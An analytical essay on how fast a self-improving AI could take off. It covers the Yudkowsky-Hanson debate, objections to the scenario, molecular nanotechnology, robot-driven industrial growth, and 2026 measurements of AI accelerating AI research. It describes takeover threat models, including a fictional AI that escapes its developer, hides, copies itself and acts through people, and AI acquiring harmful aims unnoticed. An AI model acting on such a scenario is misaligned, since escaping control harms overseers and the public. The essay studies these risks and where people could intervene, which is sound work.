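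The strength of the effect depends on how long the leader's head start is compared with the takeoff. A three-month lead is decisive if the takeoff lasts a week. If the takeoff lasts three years, the second project is still close behind when the first becomes dangerous, and governments have had time to notice both.

### Reasons to expect a jump

Yudkowsky expects a jump mainly because an AI that gets better at designing AI can improve the ability it uses to improve itself. Human brains, by contrast, are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago, and writing and science have built on them without changing their design. Natural selection improved animals but hardly ever improved itself.

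He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others, and the course of the reaction depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. The team added uranium and graphite layer by layer, without any sudden change in method. At a *k* of 0.9994, a single split starts a chain of about 1,700 splits, which then stops. At 1.0006, where Fermi ran the reactor, the reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Steady work on AI might likewise produce little until each improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement.

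The reactor in the same example stayed under control because the reaction could not keep going without the fewer than 1 percent of neutrons that come out late, by about ten seconds on average. If it had not needed them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. A few slow steps can therefore hold back a very fast process if it cannot continue without them. For an AI, those steps might be building chips or running experiments, and a government that wanted to keep control would need to know whether the AI could do without them.

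A jump could also come from more hardware. A promising prototype might attract enough money to buy a thousand times as much computing power, or the AI might seize poorly defended computers. Yudkowsky doubted that a thousandfold increase in hardware would bring anything like a thousandfold increase in intelligence. In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he suggested that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI only ten times as fast at improving itself. An AI with 50 years of planned improvements would then need five years, or less if the early improvements sped up the later ones.

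Yudkowsky's third reason comes from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, with a prefrontal cortex six times as large, and humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their genetic material. Selection worked on human ancestors at a fairly steady rate for millions of years, and then people went from caves to skyscrapers within a few tens of thousands of years. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that one improvement had led to another, as when modelling other minds led to better modelling of one's own.

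This is suggestive, but evolution was not optimizing for technology. Apes with slightly more talent for it gained little, so the talent could stay low for a long time and then rise quickly once it became useful. AI companies reward useful ability from the start. Paul Christiano made this objection in a 2018 essay. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes that essay as passing the "gradualist torch" from Hanson to him. Much of the human advantage also comes from passing on knowledge that took thousands of years to accumulate. AI systems start with most of that knowledge in their training data, so they have already made some of the jump that humans got from culture.

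### Hanson's many small innovations

During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky called the scenario "FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting a local rise in ability over weeks or hours that would bring advances worth decades of human work, "probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology". Hanson accepted that machines might one day do nearly every mental task better than people, and that the economy might then double every month, but he disputed that the rise would be local.

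Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of a scenario in which a small team with one AI, and resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds a big innovation in software architecture and quickly pulls ahead. Hanson thought that one big innovation could not improve intelligence, which he saw as a name for being good at many tasks, each of which needs its own well-made parts. To outdo the world, a project would need better versions of thousands of those parts, while everyone else was also trying to improve them and selling the results to one another. He compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it alone.

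Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history, in a post that the two of them reprint. He argued that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, the biggest accelerations in growth should coincide with them. In human history, those changes would be writing and science. But farming and industry sped up growth about as much as the arrival of humans did. Hanson did not think writing had caused farming, because few early farmers could write and what people did write had little to do with growing crops. He also did not think scientific thinking alone had caused industry.

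Yudkowsky replied in November 2008 that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing. If a new kind of wolf used 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better, the same number of rabbits would feed fewer wolves, so the population would fall even though evolution had improved the wolf. This example doesn't answer a question Hanson had already asked in June, in the comments under his own post. He asked why, if such changes did not cause the accelerations of the past, we should expect the next one to cause a leap. Yudkowsky's case rests on the claim that a mind that could change every part of itself would be unlike anything before it. That may be true, but it would mean that neither side can use history as evidence.

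Yudkowsky accepted that some routes to greater intelligence would be slow. If companies began selling a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years, because human brains would still be doing the improving. But he objected to giving enhanced people and self-improving AI the same growth rate.

Hanson has since become more confident that such a scenario is unlikely. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he puts its chance at much less than 1 percent. It requires an advance that comes in one large lump, improves abilities broadly and stays secret within one project for a long time, and each of these properties is rare. If one advance in ten had each property, and the three were unrelated, one in a thousand would have them all. The AI must also develop harmful aims without its owners noticing, although they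 have every reason to test such a profitable product.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each got something important right. A single general training method produced systems that can write, program and prove theorems, where Hanson had expected a slow accumulation of separate parts. But no project has pulled far ahead of the others. Aaronson described separate proofs of VP≠VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November 2026. These suggest a small lead at most, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Neither fact settles what would happen if one company's AI took over all of the company's research.

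### Hall's objection to the starting point

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, made a different objection in his 2008 paper *Engineering Utopia*. He argued that many stories about an overnight takeoff are circular, because the AI needs superhuman abilities at the start to improve itself as fast as the story requires. An AI that had only just reached human level would do better to specialise in what it did best and buy everything else, because the rest of the world keeps improving its products and one newcomer could not keep up with all of it.

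If 10,000 people work on AI and a machine as able as one of them joins in, progress speeds up by a hundredth of a percent. If the machine runs a million times as fast, it does the work of 100 fields that size, at least where the work is only thinking. The result depends almost entirely on the speed and number of copies assumed at the start.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI need not be superhuman to begin improving itself. It might start well below human level at most things, gain hardware by ordinary means, and reach the point where it can do AI research as people do. He expects the real explosion at that point. He has since added that he is confident only about minds well above the level of the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann, and less sure the further below that level an AI starts.

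This is a fair reply about self-improvement, which can start slowly, but it does not justify the one-week timeline. Yudkowsky counts the week from when an AI that already runs a million times as fast as a person can design working molecules, which is the kind of starting point Hall complained about. Reaching that point could take years, and people would be able to watch most of the progress.

### Thorstad on the growth assumptions

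The philosopher David Thorstad aims at Chalmers and Bostrom more than at Yudkowsky, but his objections apply to any version that needs intelligence to grow very fast for a long time. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives five:

- An extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to less than one.
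- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process, however much an AI speeds up the rest.
- Energy, money and the laws of physics run short. The smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

Thorstad adds that there is little evidence for the opposing view. Chalmers supports the claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. This is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

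Yudkowsky had answered some of this before Thorstad wrote. He responded in 2008 to the suggestion that each step might need exponentially more work, arguing that natural selection had produced human intelligence under roughly constant pressure, without needing exponentially more time for each gain. He also argued that self-reinforcing progress should either die out or explode, and that returns would have to diminish in exactly the right way to give a soft takeoff. That is too strong, because in Shulman's equation for uploads, a wide range of diminishing returns produces continued growth in which each doubling takes longer than the last. Yudkowsky was more cautious in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he treated the returns from reinvesting intelligence as an open question that deserved serious study.

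Thorstad's point about ideas is weaker when the researchers are machines. He notes that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years. Each of those roughly 21 doublings therefore took about 14 percent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, the designers run on the chips they design. If each doubling needs 14 percent more research but the designers think twice as fast, it takes 57 percent as long as the last. The whole series then takes 4.7 years instead of four. Falling productivity mattered much more for human researchers because they could not double their speed with each new chip.

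The fifth point depends on how one measures ability. A chess player rated 400 rating points above an opponent can expect to score ten times as much as that opponent. If a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Neither ratings nor odds are obviously the right scale for intelligence, so it is hard to say whether computers have improved slowly or quickly.

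Bottlenecks are the more serious objection. The 4.7-year figure leaves no time for building chips, and the time needed to build them would set a minimum length for every cycle. In Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology therefore lets the AI avoid slow factories as it improves itself, as well as act on the world. Without it, an AI would have to get most of its gains from better software on existing hardware. That might be enough to pass human level by a wide margin. Thorstad allows that research can carry AI "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what exists now, and a first mover might not need much more.

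### The scenario in 2025

AI did not develop as Yudkowsky's early plans assumed. In those plans, programmers understand the seed AI's design and build its aims into it. Companies now make their most capable systems by training layered neural networks. In the 2008 chapter, he compared the early hope that such networks would become intelligent through training to alchemy. He has acknowledged that this kind of AI advanced and generalised earlier and faster than his position against Hanson had implied.

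He had also described another path in 2008, in which people accumulate methods that work without deeply understanding the result, and trust it to be friendly anyway. That path is the main subject of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They argue that companies grow AI systems more than they design them, so nobody chooses the systems' aims, and training for good behaviour does not guarantee good ones.

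Speed matters less to this argument. In the book's fictional example, an AI escapes from the company that made it, hides, copies itself, earns money and works through people. It gets its own machinery only late in the story. Yudkowsky and Soares still think that AI could improve itself very quickly and that technology far beyond today's is possible, but their conclusion no longer depends on a takeoff that lasts a week. An AI that needs years to become independent of people could still win if they do not recognise its aims in time.

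That leaves more opportunities to intervene than the 2001 table did, since an AI that relies on human helpers and rented computers can lose both. This is one reason Yudkowsky now works to stop the development of superintelligence, though he once hoped to build a friendly one first. But he still agrees with the last row of the table. He and Soares argue that developers can test their methods as often as they like on AI too weak to overpower them, but the first real test comes with an AI that is strong enough, and nobody can repeat that test if their methods fail.

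## Whether molecular nanotechnology could be built quickly

Yudkowsky's week-long route depends on molecular nanotechnology, and Kurzweil's nanorobots would need something similar. Nobody has built such machinery. The case that it could be built rests on calculations, the example of living cells, and slow experiments with single atoms.

### Drexler's assembler

Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let random collisions bring them together. In 1981 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that a machine could instead hold reactive molecules in exact positions, so that each reaction happens only where the designer wants it. In his book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he called this machine an assembler. It would bond atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", according to the definition in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Drexler accepted in his book that an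 assembler could not build some possible objects.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's description of an assembler, a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. Conveyors bring molecules to the arm, a reader takes instructions from a tape, and the arm adds the molecules one by one. Because the arm is about 50 million times shorter than a human arm, Drexler expected it to be able to move back and forth about 50 million times as fast.

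A machine that builds whatever its tape describes can also copy itself and its tape. Drexler assumed a replicator made of a billion atoms that assembles a million atoms a second, so it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours and 36 doublings there would be more than 68 billion replicators, weighing only about a milligram in total. At the same rate of doubling, they would weigh a tonne 18 hours after the start.

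Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) includes a more detailed but slower design. As Freitas and Merkle describe it, this "minimal assembler" has about 20 million atoms and 100 moving parts in a helium-filled box a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Pressure pulses sent through the surrounding liquid drive its arm. At about 200 operations a second, it needs about a day to build something as complex as itself. That is about 80 times as long as the faster design takes, though the minimal assembler has only a fiftieth as many atoms. Freitas and Merkle, who support the idea, found no method in the design for releasing a finished copy without disturbing the inside of its parent.

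Drexler later preferred factories to free-floating replicators. *Nanosystems* describes a factory that would make about a kilogram of product an hour, with small arms passing parts to larger ones.

### Forty doublings

Machinery that starts at one gram and keeps doubling reaches a million tonnes (a trillion grams, or about 2⁴⁰) after 40 doublings. That takes 40 hours if it doubles every hour, 40 days if it doubles every day and 40 years if it doubles every year.

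This arithmetic leaves out energy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder estimates that the minimum energy needed to make most materials ranges from a few megajoules to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the last of 40 hourly doublings would add half a million tonnes and use 1.4 terawatts for an hour. That is about 40 percent of the world's average electricity use, and two doublings later the machines would need more than all of it.

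They would also have to get rid of heat. If they used three times the minimum energy, they would give off 2.8 terawatts of excess heat during that last hour. Spread over 1,000 square kilometres, this would be nearly three times as intense as midday sunshine.

Raw material is a tighter limit for the 1992 design. The assembler needs molecules that chemists have already made by conventional methods, each with a "handle" of several dozen atoms for the machine to grip. The handles become waste, which takes up more space than the product. Making a million tonnes of assemblers would first require well over a million tonnes of specialised chemicals, and the chemical plants that supply them do not double every hour. A replicator that used natural materials such as rock or air would avoid this, but it might run short of a particular element. *Grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on runaway replicators,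 gives the example of iron, which often limits the growth of algae and bacteria.

Errors also add up. Drexler thought the minimal assembler could tolerate one mistake in 100 million operations. If each atom takes one operation, the average copy contains 0.2 mistakes and about 82 percent of copies contain none. Even if every mistake were fatal, reaching a million tonnes would take 46 rounds of copying instead of 40. But at the same error rate, the billion-atom replicator of 1986 would average ten mistakes, and only one copy in 22,000 would be perfect. Larger machines therefore need a much lower error rate or a way to keep working despite errors.

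### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that mechanical self-copying nanobots were impossible. He and Drexler then exchanged four letters. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced them in the American Chemical Society's magazine.

Smalley originally objected that an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site to control a reaction, and that its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins also control reactions without such fingers.

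Smalley argued that an assembler that worked like an enzyme would need water, and so could not make anything that water destroys. Biology has never produced silicon crystals, steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He also asked how the assembler would find the right enzyme, detect damage to it and correct mistakes.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control the process, conveyors would move materials, and spare parts would cover failures, as in ordinary factories. Keeping molecules apart until they are meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions, and chemical groups placed next to the reaction site could do much of what a solvent does. He pointed out that chemists already make diamond, metals and semiconductors from vapour.

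Smalley ended by arguing that molecules pushed together will react, but usually in the wrong way, just as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love. He thought that only a very short list of reactions would work reliably under mechanical control, and that doing better would require a tool much like an enzyme, working in a liquid.

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers and water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reports that he wrote the following June that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions, but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water. Smalley's point about the short list of reactions was stronger, because Drexler could answer it only with calculations. A general assembler needs a long list of reactions that work almost every time, and only experiments can establish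 such a list.

### Noise, friction and missing tools

The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), written at the request of the US Congress, found the question hard to judge because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict what speed, error rate or efficiency the systems he described would eventually reach, or which research would lead to them.

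Part of the difficulty is circular, because the tools for building these structures would have to be structures of the same kind. A computer model can show that a part would be stable once it existed, but not how to make the first one. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which came 54 years before the first satellite, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built.

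The physicist Richard Jones made more specific criticisms in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. At room temperature every molecule shakes, and small parts bend more easily than large ones. Jones agreed with Drexler's calculation that the tip of an arm would wander by less than the width of an atom. But this does not guarantee that a whole machine would work when its gears, shafts and mountings are all shaking too, so Jones wanted simulations of complete mechanisms at realistic temperatures.

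Another problem is that unfinished diamond surfaces can rearrange themselves into graphite. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* gave adamantane as a counterexample. It is a ten-carbon fragment of diamond whose outer bonds all end in hydrogen, and it stays intact when it melts at 270°C instead of turning into graphite. The same commenter noted that probe microscopes, which sense a surface with a very fine tip, already work with atomic precision at room temperature. Both facts partly support Drexler. Hydrogen can cover a finished part, but a part under construction needs a bare, reactive spot where the next piece attaches.

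Surfaces also matter more as machines shrink, so small moving parts tend to stick. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says this problem has been known since at least 1959 and cites detailed calculations for parts designed to avoid it. Physicists have since measured extremely low friction between clean sheets of graphite whose atoms do not line up, so sticking is not inevitable. Nobody has tested a machine with thousands of such surfaces. Since 2001, the Nanofactory Collaboration, which wants to build Drexler's kind of factory, has kept a list of unsolved technical problems that includes Jones's. The two sides disagree more about whether the problems can be solved than about which ones remain.

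### What living cells prove

Molecular machines can copy themselves, because bacteria do. A bacterium in good conditions divides about every 20 minutes, and Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* notes that 20 generations turn one into more than a million. A bacterium's ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins, including those of new ribosomes. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes kinesins, proteins in larger cells that haul cargo along fibres at up to 200 steps a second. All this happens amid constant thermal shaking, so the shaking alone cannot make molecular machinery impossible.

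Bacteria also show that exponential growth usually ends when a resource runs out. If one bacterium and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but they run out of food first.

Cells are weaker evidence for machines made of diamond or metal. Most of their working parts are soft, operate in water and use random motion, while Drexler's parts would be stiff and resist that motion. Organisms make some hard materials, such as bone, seashells and the glassy shells of algae, but none of those on Smalley's list. This does not prove that molecular machines could not make them, since a silicon chip would have been no use to an organism and evolution could keep only changes that helped at the time.

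Fast copying is also not enough to run an economy. Binder notes that some algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity, hold up a large structure or send power over long distances.

### What laboratories can build in 2026

AI has helped most with proteins. In 2020, Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold system could predict the shapes of most proteins from their chemical sequences, a problem that had been open for about 50 years. Other AI programs now do the reverse, suggesting a sequence for a desired shape. David Baker's group at the University of Washington has designed new enzymes this way. It has also made protein rings that turn around protein axles, though they turn at random because nothing drives them in one direction.

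DNA is easier to design with because its units pair up by simple rules, so AI has added less. Researchers can fold a long strand into almost any small shape. In 2018 a team in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long and swung it with electric fields. In 2023 researchers at New York University reported DNA robots that copy themselves by lining up ready-made pieces of DNA while people control the temperature and light. This is real self-copying, but someone else has to make the pieces.

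Probe microscopes come closest to Drexler's idea of putting each atom in a chosen place. In 1989 IBM researchers spelled "IBM" with 35 xenon atoms. By 2004, according to the National Research Council, Australian scientists could put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. A company that grew out of that work has since used the method to make a quantum processor with 11 qubits, its basic units of information. AI programs can now move some atoms without a human operator and recognise when the microscope's tip needs repair.

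None of these tools is close to a general assembler. Proteins and DNA machines work in a narrow range of soft materials, and microscopes work on carefully prepared surfaces. Even at one atom per second, which would be fast, a microscope would take 32 years to place the billion atoms of Drexler's 1986 replicator. Nobody has shown an artificial machine that can build another as complex as itself from simple chemicals.

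### Thinking time and laboratory time

AI has recently solved mathematical problems quickly partly because a computer can check a proof. A computer can check the design of a molecular machine only as well as it can simulate the machine. Standard quantum simulations take roughly eight times as much computation when the number of atoms doubles, so simulating a machine with a thousand times as many atoms takes roughly a billion times as much. Faster methods, including ones that use AI, rely on approximations. These can be very accurate for molecules similar to those already measured, but a new kind of machine would often be unlike those molecules.

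Experiments are therefore still necessary, and some take a fixed time no matter how clever the experimenter is. Suppose the first assembler needs 100 rounds of design and testing, each with four weeks of thought and two weeks in the laboratory. People would take about eleven and a half years, and an AI that thought instantly would still take nearly four. If each test took only 72 hours, the fastest laboratory turnaround Yudkowsky mentions, the AI would finish in about ten months.

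An AI could save time by testing many designs at once. In 2023 Baker's group reported that about 19 percent of the proteins it had designed with an AI program to bind particular targets did bind them in the laboratory. At that success rate, a project that needs ten such parts and tests 20 designs for each has an 86 percent chance of finding a working design for all ten in one round. But this works only for parts that can be tested separately. If one machine has to build the next, the second can't be tested until the first works.

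The main uncertainty in Yudkowsky's scenario is how much an AI could cut the number of rounds. In a plan published by the Lifeboat Foundation, Freitas and colleagues estimated that just building very simple diamond structures with a probe microscope would take five years and about $5 million, and warned that it could easily take twice as long and cost ten times as much. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes, but nobody knows how much of those five years was for thinking.

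The delay would shrink once the early machines worked. A tiny machine that could run and measure its own experiments might finish a round of them in seconds, and progress could then be as fast as Yudkowsky imagines. The best time to intervene would therefore be before that point, while the AI still had to order molecules and use other people's laboratories.

### Robots that build robots

An AI without nanotechnology could still expand through ordinary factories. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this expansion to begin after AI has started to improve itself and to go more slowly at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI immediately but would need years to manufacture millions of robots.

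AI would first direct human workers, perhaps through phones with cameras and microphones. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Better work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Robots would then replace the workers, and whole networks of factories could copy themselves. Nanotechnology would come last and speed up growth further, since smaller machines can generally copy themselves faster. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI gets nanotechnology near the start. Davidson and Hadshar allow that this could happen and say it would make growth faster.

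They tentatively put the first doubling of the robot population at about a year, though they write "a few years" in an appendix. One of their two methods compares what American factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to add as much value as those buildings and equipment are worth. Better management by AI might cut this time by a factor of two to four.

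The doublings should then speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the population. If it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year, the robots double 18 times in about six years, from 100,000 to 26 billion, and after that each doubling takes less than a week. Yudkowsky's 1996 series follows the same pattern, with computer chips instead of factories. If the growth rate doubles only after every five doublings, the robots start doubling weekly after nearly ten years, when there are about 100 trillion of them. Davidson and Hadshar think that is roughly the most the Earth's sunlight could support.

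Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar starting figure in a different way. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, replaced the workers in his model with robots and computers, and calculated how fast the system could reproduce itself. With present methods, it would double about once a year. If it spent half its output on people, it would double every 20 months. But today's economy has the wrong mix of factories, so the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years and the next about two.

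In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by changing production methods without inventing new ones. Factories would need no offices, machines would not have to last for decades, and old methods that use more labour and less equipment would become worthwhile again.

Construction time makes further gains difficult. In Binder's simplified model, an economy that reinvests everything grows at a rate *g* given by:

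*g* = *k* × e^(−*gT*)

Here *k* is how much new equipment each unit of equipment makes in a year, and *T* is how long the new equipment takes to start work. Suppose each factory makes its own worth of equipment every month. With no delay, the economy doubles every three weeks. With a six-month delay, it doubles about every three months, and making the factories twice as productive shortens that only to a little over two months. AI can reduce the time spent on permits and planning, but physical delays remain, such as waiting for concrete to set.

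Chips might be a harder limit than concrete. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that anyone could double advanced chip production every year, because chipmaking machines are so complex. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment the economy needs, but conceded that his industry categories might hide a bottleneck.

| What doubles | Estimated doubling time | Time to grow a thousandfold |
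|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator, 1986 | 17 minutes | 3 hours |
| Drexler's minimal assembler, 1992 | About a day | 10 days |
| Solar power system designed to spread quickly (Binder) | 10 days to a month | 3 to 10 months |
| Automated economy, existing methods rearranged (Binder) | 4 to 8 months | 3 to 7 years |
| Automated economy, present methods (Binder) | About a year | 10 years |
| First robots (Davidson and Hadshar) | About a year | 10 years, or less if growth speeds up |

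Nanotechnology would still face some of the limits in the lower half of the table. Binder calculates that any system that stores solar power overnight and sends it across a country will take weeks to double, whatever it is made of, because batteries and cables take so much energy to produce. Machines that did all their work where the sunlight fell might double in several days.

The 40-year figure is also too long for robots, because a robot factory can begin at 10,000 tonnes instead of one gram. It then needs only seven doublings to pass a million tonnes. At one doubling a year, that still takes seven years, in buildings that other governments can see and count. Binder points out that a country that starts two years before its rivals will have four times their production. With machinery that doubled every hour, a two-hour lead would give the same advantage.

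## AI that speeds up AI research: the measurements of 2025 and 2026

A better way of training AI needs no new factory, so a company can write the code this week and use it in its next model, whereas robot factories might double once a year. AI research is also the only route to a takeoff where people can already measure a mind helping to build a more capable successor. The measurements published in 2026 suggest that AI now speeds up AI research noticeably, but not yet enough to keep the process going without more people and chips.

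### How the loop works

Companies train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. In reinforcement learning (RL), the network attempts tasks such as maths problems and programming jobs, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good results. To improve either stage, researchers think of a change, write the code, test it on small models and put it into the next large training run if it still helps as the models grow.

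AI now does part of almost every step of AI research. It writes and runs code, manages experiments, and makes and grades practice tasks for its successor. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions an early example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 percent.

The share of the work that AI does has grown quickly since then. According to Anthropic, the amount of code each of its engineers added per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when its model Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.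 Writing code is also only part of research. If it took half of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would go about 1.8 times as fast.

People still decide what to work on, direct the AI and review what it writes. They may also be better than AI at guessing which ideas deserve an expensive test, a skill researchers call taste. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from the companies' own tests. Models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but the models often fail at complex debugging.

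An AI improvement cycle ends when the new model starts work on the next one. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. A cycle therefore takes months, while one with enhanced children would take more than twenty years. Some gains come sooner, because a program that speeds up experiments helps as soon as it works.

### The return on research

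Whether later cycles get shorter depends mostly on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this with software efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computing power:

efficiency = (cumulative research effort)^*r*

If *r* is 1, doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency. If *r* is below 1, doubling the research buys less than that.

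If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Since the workforce also doubles, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Shulman's 2008 equation works the same way, with uploaded engineers in place of AI researchers.

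If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Limit of the whole series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 40 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 75 months | 110 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | none |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 53 years | none |

As with Yudkowsky's 1996 series, the growth would keep speeding up until something stopped it before it reached the limit. With an *r* of 0.7, the AI researchers still make progress, and there are more of them every year, but the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows.

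The length of a takeoff depends on how long the first doubling takes as well as on *r*, because every time in the table scales with the first doubling. If that doubling took one month instead of 12, the series for an *r* of 1.2 would reach its limit in about nine months instead of 110.

Economists estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency grows with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at the leading companies and the computing power available for experiments have also each roughly tripled every year, which makes *r* equal to 1, on the boundary.

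That figure is very uncertain. Another estimate they cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year, which would make *r* about 2.1. Effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency triples, *r* is about 0.7. The available data are therefore consistent with anything from an explosion in a few years to a long slowdown.

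### When thinking needs computers

AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and running more of them does not create more of it. This limit might stop the loop even if *r* is well above 1. Whitfill and Wu analyzed the case where a company's supply of chips stays fixed and only its software improves.

The answer depends on what economists call the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and computing power count equally in research. A company keeps its computing power for experiments constant and gets a million times as much thinking:

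- With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 250,000 times.
- With an elasticity of 1, it rises 1,000 times.
- With an elasticity of 0.5, it does not quite double.

In the first case, careful thought can replace experiments because the AI researchers choose better tests or learn more from small ones. An *r* above 1 is then enough for an explosion. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and equal weights, *r* has to be above 2, so the 1.2 in the table would not be enough. In the third case, the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for computers. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans would eventually cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

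They tried to measure the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, one can probably replace the other easily. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those experiments get more expensive as the models grow, even while chips get cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace these experiments at all.

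Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, they therefore came close to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, have since cited an estimate that OpenAI used far more computing for experiments than for training in 2024, with 90 percent of its research and development computing going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs.

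A company can also add chips, and the computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If efficiency triples each year, software accounts for only about two fifths of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. More capable AI brings in more money, which buys more chips, so the loop has a second, slower path. But this path depends on factories, power stations and investors, all of which a government can see.

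### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep getting faster even if the number of people and chips stayed the same. Full automation is not necessary for this, nor is it sufficient, because an automated laboratory can still slow down if ideas get harder to find. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations because people use it for everything from a tool that helps make better tools to a fully automated laboratory.

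Their condition has three parts:

*r* × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI ability) > 1

The measure of ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score, so each extra point takes roughly 15 percent more efficiency. With *r* equal to 1, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

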